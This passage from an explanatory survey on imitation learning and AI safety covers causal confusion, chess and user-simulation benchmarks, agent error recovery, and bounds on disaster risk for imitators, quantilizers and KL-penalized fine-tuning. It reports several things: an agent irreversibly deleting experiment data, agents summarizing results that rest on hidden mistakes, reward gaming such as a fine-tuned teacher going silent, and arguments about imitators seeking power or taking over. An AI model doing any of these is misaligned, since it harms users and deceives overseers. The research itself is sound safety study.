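In the dashboard example, the model class contains a good policy, but the recordings barely distinguish it from a bad one. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then find the right set by asking the demonstrator about a few states, or by running the candidate policies and measuring their reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the problem using only recordings, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where the human demonstrators were looking. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* expresses doubt that methods without interaction can offer strong guarantees.

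### When a clone treats its own actions as evidence

The problem is harder if the demonstrator knew something that the recordings omit. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show the choice of box and what was inside, but not how the demonstrator knew.

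A model that fits these recordings perfectly opens each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box it opened contains the prize, because the opened box always did in the recordings, but the actual chance is one half. The demonstrator's choice was evidence of where the prize was, while the model's own choice is random and gives no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. They correct it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which leave the probability of each hidden fact unchanged, and by learning only from what happens afterwards. This requires knowing which variables influence which. The problem does not arise if the model can observe the hidden fact before it acts.

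The false prediction does no further harm when there is only one choice, but over many choices it can stop the clone from responding to feedback. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* uses a test game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the player sees a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong.

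Suppose one of five levers is correct, the demonstrator pulls it 90% of the time, and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The clone starts by pulling a random lever, which is wrong, and sees a minus. It treats its own pull as evidence, as if the demonstrator had made it. The demonstrator pulls a lever 36 times as often when it is correct as when it is wrong (0.9 compared with 0.025), but a minus is only 4 times as likely when the lever is wrong as when it is correct (0.8 compared with 0.2). The clone's probability that the lever is correct therefore rises from 20% to 69%, and then to 95% if it pulls the lever again and sees another minus. A learner that didn't treat its own pull as evidence would lower the probability to 6% after the first minus.

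In the settings where cloning failed, the clone kept pulling its first lever, so even after 2,000 steps of feedback it was right in only one game in five. The researchers gave the clone the demonstrator's exact probabilities, so more recordings would not have helped. A learner that treated its own actions as interventions matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

Small changes in the game can decide whether the clone gets stuck. If the feedback were right 99% of the time, a minus would count against the lever by a factor of 99, enough to outweigh the pull. A less reliable demonstrator also makes the clone less likely to get stuck, because each pull is then weaker evidence for the lever.

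The same researchers tested a simulated running robot whose target speed only the demonstrator could see, though the imitator received a signal when it ran too fast or too slowly. Giving the behavior-cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its reward, while the interactive algorithm DAgger could use the history without a sharp drop in reward. Longer histories helped the robot policies of Zeng and colleagues, perhaps because the information missing in their tasks was about earlier steps.

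### How well models predict people's choices

Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues built to predict choices in psychology experiments, covers an unusually wide range of tasks. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), it is a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that its training data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur outperformed the best specialized model for every task.

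Pirolli objects that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises related theoretical concerns. An imitator only has to match behavior, so these objections matter for imitation mainly in situations unlike the experiments, where a model that works differently from people may also behave differently. Centaur outperforms earlier models, but that doesn't show how closely it matches people.

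Chess gives a more direct measure, because websites have recorded enormous numbers of games. Researchers usually report move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Maia-2, which trained on 169 million games, reached 53.25%. *Otter* (2026) compares this result with a smaller model, tested on 1.1 million positions divided equally among 11 levels of skill:

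| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Otter, current position only | 47.61% |
| Maia-2, current position only | 53.25% |
| Otter, with earlier moves and the clock | 55.23% |

Adding earlier moves and the clock raised Otter's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, so part of the gap between model and player came from missing information. Otter achieved this gain with 34% fewer parameters than Maia-2 and about 31% less training data. Larger models may also narrow the gap, since Maia-2 did better than Otter when both used only the position, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data. Otter's developers took the Maia-2 figure from the Maia-2 paper, so the 2-point difference between the best Otter and Maia-2 is less certain than the gain within Otter. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a newer model, Maia-3, which is the most accurate predictor of human moves according to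 *Matilda* (2026).

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, so a model with 55% accuracy isn't necessarily wrong about people 45% of the time. If a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, no model can predict more than 60% of the choices. A model that always plays the first move reaches that limit, although its total variation distance from the player is 0.4. Move-matching accuracy therefore can't separate a player's variability from the model's error, and it can hide the loss of rarer moves.

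The tests also leave out some difficult moves. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that benchmarks commonly exclude the first ten half-moves of each game and moves made under severe time pressure. An imitator that plays a complete game has to make these moves too.

Predicting a particular chess player is harder than predicting an average player of the same strength. *Matilda* cites a study in which fine-tuning an early Maia model on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games from that player. With about 1,000 games, the unmodified model was often better. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning Maia-2 on individuals improved average accuracy by 0.5%. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* needs fewer games because it starts its model of each new player from a similar player with many recorded games.

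These scores all concern positions that people reached. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which is about teams of chess programs, not the psychology model, tested Maia in less familiar positions. Maia played on a team with a stronger program, Leela, and each move was chosen at random from their two suggestions. Maia still showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for. But while people tend to overlook backward moves, Maia avoided them no more than Leela did. Its likeness to people seems to carry over only partly to new positions.

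### How simulated users differ from real ones

Developers also use language models to imitate chatbot users, often to test an assistant without paying people to talk to it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than real people, offered more information at once, and stayed cooperative when the assistant made mistakes. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

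Apart from sampling error, this difference in success rates means that the total variation distance between the real dialogues and those with the most lenient simulator is at least 0.14. The true distance is probably much larger, because many differences in wording and behavior don't affect success.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. The simulators lacked some common behaviors of real users and added others that real users don't show. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step toward closing the gap.

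A simulator may score higher than people on dialogue quality and still imitate them poorly. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and a set of reference users 0.772. The simulated dialogues were often longer, and the judge's criteria favored follow-up questions and steady progress. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend least on length, the two groups scored within 0.03 of each other.

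*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when developers evaluate assistants. The two findings are compatible, because a simulator that is too patient with every assistant could still rank the assistants correctly. The excessive politeness may also come from training a general-purpose model to be a helpful assistant, so a model trained only on what users write might have different faults.

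### Errors that end a task and errors that can be undone

Suppose an imitator that is on track makes an error with probability e = 0.001 at each step. If a single error ends the task, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Now suppose that an imitator that is off track returns with probability r = 0.05 at each step. An error then lasts 20 steps on average, and the imitator soon reaches a balance in which it leaves the track as often as it returns:

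share of time off track = e / (e + r) = 0.001 / 0.051 ≈ 2%

Over 10,000 steps, the cloned policy makes about ten errors and spends about 200 steps off track. The table shows how much the recovery rate matters when the error rate stays at 0.001.

| Chance of recovery per step | Average length of an error | Time off track over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rest of the task | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 48% |
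| 0.05 | 20 steps | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.2% |

Almost every run still contains an error, whatever the recovery rate. Distances between whole runs, including the error floor, can therefore be near their maximum even when the imitator loses only 2% of the reward.

If even a few errors are permanent, they eventually dominate. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.05 but one error in a hundred can't be undone. A permanent error then occurs in about 9% of 10,000-step runs and 62% of 100,000-step runs. On long tasks, reducing permanent errors can therefore matter more than reducing the total error rate.

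### How often current agents recover

Several recent studies measure errors and recovery in AI agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks. These agents first learned to predict text, much of it written by people, but current ones also train by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. Their recovery rates are therefore only indirect evidence about a model trained purely to imitate people.

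*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of desktop and web tasks. They counted an error as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help before the run ended. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to measure recovery by a much smaller model in dialogues that require software tools.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
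| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 18.7% |

The tasks and methods differ, so only the three desktop results are directly comparable. On tasks where all three of those models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was still about 21 percentage points higher than the older Claude model's. But stronger models don't always correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites an experiment on reasoning problems in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside feedback, while a much more accurate model corrected 16.7%. The stronger model's remaining errors may have been harder to correct.

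A constant recovery rate poorly describes the agents studied by Duan and colleagues. When they recovered, they typically did so within two or three steps, but about 45% of the errors in the desktop tasks remained when the run ended. If all of those errors were permanent, an agent with an error rate of 0.001 per step would avoid a permanent error in only about 1% of runs of 10,000 steps. That estimate may be too low, because an agent might resolve some of the errors in a longer run.

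A single unresolved error was often enough to make an agent fail the task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none.

An agent can also resume sensible behavior without repairing the damage. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two areas, human annotators had labeled each step as correct or incorrect:

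| Next step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If these rates stayed constant, the formula for time off track would give about 5% wrong steps in software engineering and 11% in computer use. Yet after their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct. For example, an agent may write a careful summary of a result that rests on an earlier mistake.

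Feedback from the environment seems to help agents solve tasks more than noticing their own mistakes does. Software-engineering agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but solved 72% of tasks, because failed tests and error messages pointed them to the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. A run can also count as solved even when the agent did permanent damage. In one such run, an agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

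### Errors in a model's own context

Errors may cluster because one error causes the next, or because some tasks are harder or some agents weaker. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple arithmetic task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first turn right.

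If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p and one error ends the task, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns. That is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement per turn can greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete. But in the experiment, the best model that answered without first reasoning in writing fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn declined as the task went on.

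To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors increased. Because they changed only the earlier answers, the drop shows that errors in a model's context can cause further errors.

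Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Suppose one author in ten is careless and gets 30% of steps wrong, while the others get 1% wrong. The average error rate is 3.9%. An author who makes an error at the first step has a 77% chance of being careless, so the expected error rate at that author's next step is 23%.

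This inference is correct for human texts, and a perfect clone that wrote alone would reproduce the same mix of careful and careless texts. But if an imperfect clone makes an error that a careful author would not have made, it continues as a careless author would, with an error rate six times the average. So a small error in the imitation can grow even if nothing in the outside world changes.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, whereas smaller ones had lost accuracy from the length of the text alone. But errors in the history still made the large models less accurate. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older information.

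Artificial arithmetic is much simpler than most real work. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models' context left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn depended less on earlier ones. The models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer even when an error would be the more likely continuation. If that training explains the improvement, a model trained only to imitate people may still become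 less accurate after its own mistakes.

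## What closeness to a human policy guarantees about rare disasters

How we measure closeness determines whether an imitator close to a person who almost never causes a disaster will also almost never cause one. By the measures that most imitation theorems use, an imitator can be within 1% of the person and still cause disasters ten million times as often. Some methods aim for a stronger guarantee by limiting how much more likely the imitator is than the person to take any action, or by asking the person for help, but the best-known guarantees depend on an accurate model of the person.

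### The highest chance of disaster under each measure

Suppose a human has a chance p of one in a billion of causing a disaster during a task, and the imitator has a chance q. If we sort all runs into those with a disaster and those without, the distance between the human's and the imitator's distributions cannot increase. The distance between the pairs (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) is therefore at most the distance between the distributions over whole runs. The highest possible chance of disaster is the largest q that meets this condition. For a limit of c on reverse KL, it is the solution of

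q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = c

| Measure over the whole task | Limit | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 nats | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 1 nat | 0.63 |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 nats | 0.0008 |
| Reverse KL | 1 nat | 0.06 |
| Ratio of imitator's to human's probability, for any event | 1,000 | 0.000001 |

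An imitator that causes a disaster in 1% of runs and otherwise behaves exactly like the human reaches the first three limits. Forward KL stays small because it averages over the human's runs, which almost never contain a disaster. The imitator's disasters only make each ordinary run 1% less likely than it is under the human policy, which adds 0.01 nats.

Reverse KL averages over the imitator's runs, so it weights disasters by how often the imitator causes them. The same imitator has a reverse KL of 0.15 nats, because disaster is ten million times as likely with it as with the human. But reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the human's chance of disaster were a thousand times lower, at one in a trillion, a reverse KL limit of 1 nat would still allow the imitator a 4.3% chance of disaster, compared with 5.9% before. Limits on total variation and forward KL would allow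 almost the same chance as before.

Of the limits in the table, only the limit on the ratio scales with the human's own chance of disaster. But it must hold for the whole run, because the ratios at each step multiply. If each action can be up to 1% more likely than under the human policy, the ratio can reach about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, which can raise a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster to about one in 50,000.

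These figures are all upper limits, and an imitator's errors may well be harmless. To show that they are, we would need to know which errors the imitator makes, and we can't learn that from an average distance.

### How the error floor enters the limits

The agnostic guarantee bounds the squared Hellinger distance by the error floor times an approximation factor, plus a term that shrinks with more data. When the distance is small, the chance of disaster is at most roughly equal to this bound. A floor of 0.001 and a factor of 10 allow a chance of about 1%, even with unlimited recordings.

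Even without a floor, a useful guarantee about rare events requires a great deal of data. In the earlier example with a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the bound of 0.0037 allows a disaster in about one run in 270. Reducing this to one in a million would take about 37 million recordings. With a floor, no number of recordings is enough unless the floor times the factor is below about one in a million.

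Existing imitators of people do not achieve distances nearly this small. The simulated customers described earlier differed from real ones by a total variation distance of at least 0.14. A bound on that distance therefore cannot rule out that the simulated customers have a 14% chance of causing an event that real customers almost never cause.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits the ratio directly. It ranks possible actions by a utility function, then chooses at random among the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the distribution of what a human would do. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this is a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing the utility function, and maximizing can lead to harmful shortcuts if the function omits something people care about.

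A 0.1-quantilizer chooses among the top 10% of the base distribution, ranked by utility. Actions in that group become up to ten times as likely as before, and all others get zero probability. For any nonnegative loss, its expected loss is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. Similarly, a 0.001-quantilizer can raise a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster to at most one in a million. But if that disaster has the highest utility, a one-in-a-billion quantilizer always chooses it.

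*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers utility functions that omit benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of a human's actions bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. These effects average zero for the human, but a quantilizer that selects only the harmful half loses 1,000 each time. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on the hidden benefits, and without one it holds only for exact imitation of the human.

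Carey also tested quantilizers, trained by behavior cloning on the highest-scoring demonstrations, on two simple control tasks and a pinball game. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, controlling a hopping robot, where it used the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, or about 38 runs. In pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

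As Carey points out, a real quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution and can only approximate the selected part of it. Its guarantee limits the risk of disaster only to a multiple of the base distribution's risk. If the base is an imitator within 0.01 of the human in total variation, its chance of disaster can be 1% even if the human's is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer can then raise that chance to 10%, and a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it to 100%.

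On long tasks, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses anew at each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by ten at each step, and so by a billion after nine. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing over complete runs avoids this multiplication, but selecting one run from the top 0.1% takes about a thousand complete human runs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step tasks with a finite number of states and gives an efficient algorithm, under an independence assumption about costs.

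### Asking the human when models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that learns while it acts and can never restart. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. Update the weights using the actions that the demonstrator has taken so far.
2. Keep the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
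3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and choose the action with that probability.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator. Suppose two leading models give braking probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, and steering probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.90, steers with probability 0.05 and asks with probability 0.05. If one model gives a disastrous action a probability of 1% and the other gives it one in a billion, the imitator takes that action without asking with a probability of one in a billion. So if the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator would be to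 take it.

The main theorem limits the probability of an arbitrary event. Let A be the number of actions, w the prior weight of the true policy and t the number of steps, and define S = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12). If an event has probability p when the demonstrator acts throughout, the probability that the event occurs with the imitator while the true policy stays among the leading models is at most

t²S / [ln(t²S / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³

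The theorem also assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether an action came from the imitator. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound for a one-in-a-billion event is about 4 × 10¹², which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when p is smaller than about 10^(−346,000).

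The method's definition gives a tighter limit for short tasks. An action's total probability, including the demonstrator's answers, is at most the demonstrator's probability times one plus the chance of asking. The chance of asking is at most 1, so each step can at most double a sequence's probability relative to the demonstrator's. Over ten steps, a sequence with a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator has at most about a one-in-a-million probability under the method. If the chance of asking never exceeds 1%, the sequence's probability over those ten steps is at most about 10% higher than the demonstrator's.

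These limits do not cover runs in which the true policy drops out of the leading models. The chance of that is at most α/w, which is 1% in the example and can far exceed the human's chance of disaster. Reducing it to one in a billion requires dividing α by ten million, which multiplies by 10²¹ the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. Because that limit is still finite, the imitator still asks less and less often.

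In practice, the method may make far fewer queries than the theorem permits. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. The imitator had 531,441 candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Across 20 simulations, it averaged about 487 queries in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the chance of dropping the true policy was at most about five in a billion.

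All of these results require the human's policy to be among the candidate models. Otherwise, the leading models can make similar predictions and still be wrong. In the tail-light example, every model that fits the recordings well gives both accelerations about the same probability, so the imitator rarely queries the human and chooses wrongly about half the time, a mistake the human never makes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings. They suggest that the imitator may still be safe if the best approximation in the class rarely causes the bad event, but they don't prove it. A model within 0.01 nats of the human in forward KL could still cause the event 1% of the time.

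### Why a KL penalty toward an imitator can fail

Developers often train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually the reverse KL from the fine-tuned model to the original. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty can fail when the original model only approximates a trusted human.

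Small KL divergences do not add up like ordinary distances. Suppose the human never causes a disaster, and the imitative model causes one in 1% of runs but otherwise matches the human. Its forward KL from the human is then about 0.01 nats. A fine-tuned model that behaves identically to the imitative model has zero divergence from it, but an infinite reverse KL from the human, because it sometimes causes disasters and the human never does.

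Reinforcement learning can also deliberately increase a probability that the imitator gave to a bad action by mistake. The table shows the highest chance of disaster when the penalty keeps the reverse KL of the fine-tuned model within a given limit:

| Limit on reverse KL | Base is the human (one in a billion) | Base is the imitator (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.08% | 2.7% |
| 1 nat | 6% | 36% |
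| 4.6 nats | 25% | 100% |

The problem can arise even if the model class contains the human's policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the human data, there is another that acts identically until some new kind of event happens and then maximizes reward. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so the second program's weight relative to the first depends only on how much longer it is.

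If the extra code takes 20 bits, a fine-tuned model can switch to maximizing reward with a total KL penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More human data help very little. Some simple events stop being new once they appear in the data, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Limiting total variation instead would be worse. Maximizing reward under a limit of 0.01 means moving 1% of the probability to the actions with the highest reward, even if the base policy is the human's own. If those actions are disastrous, the chance of disaster is about 1%.

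Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument with two copies of the language model Mixtral, one playing a teacher and the other a student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total KL divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

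A 10-nat limit would allow behavior that occurs in about one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the fine-tuned model's behavior was probably farther from real teachers' than from Mixtral's. But silence is not a catastrophe, and the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple.

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base. While the true policy is among its leading models, the imitator never overestimates the human's probabilities, so a limit measured against it is at least as strict as the same limit measured against the human. The fine-tuned model must be allowed to stop or ask for help. The remedy again requires the true policy to be among the candidates, and nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for large models. Even when the remedy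 works, a limit of 1 nat can allow a 6% chance of disaster.

### Results with weaker assumptions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with the assumption that if the human's action was safe in one situation, its risk in a nearby situation increases at most in proportion to the distance between them. The learner can therefore ask for help when a situation is too far from those it knows.

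This assumption is not enough by itself. The researchers prove that in the worst case, a learner that does not keep asking for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the human's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm can ask less and less often while its total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the human's. The algorithm needs no prior over models, but it still needs a class that contains the human's policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that performs nearly as well as the human while gradually becoming self-sufficient, even when some errors are irreparable.

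Consensus sampling does not need any model to match a human. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones are safe. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer from a random model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts no answer within R rounds, it returns none.

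In any round, the chance of producing a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the risk over 50 rounds is at most one in 20 million, however risky the third model is.

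The drawback is that the algorithm may not answer. If the two safe models have a total variation distance of 0.8, the chance of no answer is at most 35% after ten rounds and at most 0.5% after 50. For long texts, two safe models may give very different probabilities to almost every answer, so the algorithm may almost never answer. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, so the risk can accumulate over repeated use.

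Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and with four rounds it returned an image for every prompt. However, 30 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, so the experiment provides no evidence about one-in-a-billion events. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the decision, and claims a controllable limit on risk.

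When the models imitate people, it is difficult to ensure that at least s of them are safe. If every model learned from recordings that omit the tail light, they all choose wrongly half the time, and their agreement offers no protection. Models with different sensors or training data are less likely to share such an error, but the guarantee still depends on how safe the safest models are.

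## Does systematic imitation error defeat the safety case for human-imitating AI?

Some researchers expect human-imitating AI to be safe because it should do only things a human would do. Systematic imitation error removes that guarantee, since even the closest policy in the model class may do things the demonstrator never does. This doesn't necessarily make the imitator dangerous, because an error causes a disaster only if it happens where it can do great harm. Researchers disagree about how likely such an error is and whether testing would reveal it first.

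### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Because training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter consider this outcome very unlikely. Their claim doesn't cover smaller disasters.

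Most of the paper answers arguments that part of an imitator could start to pursue its own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a system must choose what to pay attention to if it is to predict people well, and that a subroutine making these choices might seek power to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this subroutine only needs to model how its choices affect the computation up to the next prediction. Its choices have never had a visible effect on the outside world, so a model that included such effects would be more complex but no more accurate.

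Yudkowsky also argued that a system that can simulate people making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan inside a simulation does nothing by itself. If the imitator simulates someone who plans to order computers by email, the plan exists in the imitator's memory, but nothing sends the emails. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to achieve a goal by the best possible means, because that is a simpler rule than achieving it as a human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings contradict this rule, because no human has ever taken over the world to ensure that they reach a goal.

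All of this assumes that an advanced imitator imitates people well. Cohen and Hutter write that an advanced learner will probably make any small change to its model that would explain the data better. But it can make only the changes that its model class allows, and none of these removes the error floor. The recordings also can't show what people would do with total control, since nobody has had it. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* adds that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case accurate imitations wouldn't be safe either.

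*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes a different way to use human-like systems. Its goal is "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). A predictably boundable system is one whose abilities engineers can predict and limit. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, such a system should reason as people do, so it would be good at chess for the same reasons a human player is. Conjecture later described training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, as components of a larger system.

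Matching people's reasoning could prevent failures like that of the driving model that brakes in response to the dashboard light. But Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023, so it is hard to judge how closely its systems would match human reasoning or what would happen where they did not.

### When the closest imitation is a failure

In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a robot whose best imitation of a human is useless. The human stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds in 95% of attempts. Otherwise, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail in almost the same way as the human. Since the human never stacks slowly, the robot's successes match nothing in the demonstrations. By many definitions of closeness, the robot therefore imitates the human best by failing every time.

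Treating the robot's failures as identical to the human's gives these distances:

| Robot's behavior | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 1.55 | 3.0 nats |
| Always succeeds slowly | 1 | 2 | Infinite |

Forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the robot never stacks quickly. The ranking would stay the same if the human failed only once in a billion attempts. Imitation can therefore turn a demonstrator's very rare mistake into the imitator's normal behavior. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do. He adds that we shouldn't want this guarantee, because the user would like the robot to stack slowly.

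In this example, engineers would notice the problem at the first attempt. It would be harder to notice if only one task in a thousand required stacking blocks and the robot imitated people well in all the others.

Christiano's own remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to change what the human demonstrates. The human performs the task successfully while trying to look like the AI, and the AI tries to look like the human. A second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the human would learn to stack slowly enough for the robot to copy. The more cautious demonstrator in the CARLA driving experiment helped in a similar way. Christiano suggests in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers already do this implicitly when they choose tasks and methods that current systems can imitate.

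After training, the AI in this scheme usually acts alone. Sometimes, at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses before the AI's action takes effect. A human then chooses an action for the same situation without seeing the AI's choice, and the evaluator guesses which action came from the AI. The AI gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right. The system can also reject any action that the evaluator thinks came from the AI. An evaluator that recognizes an action as catastrophic would identify it as the AI's.

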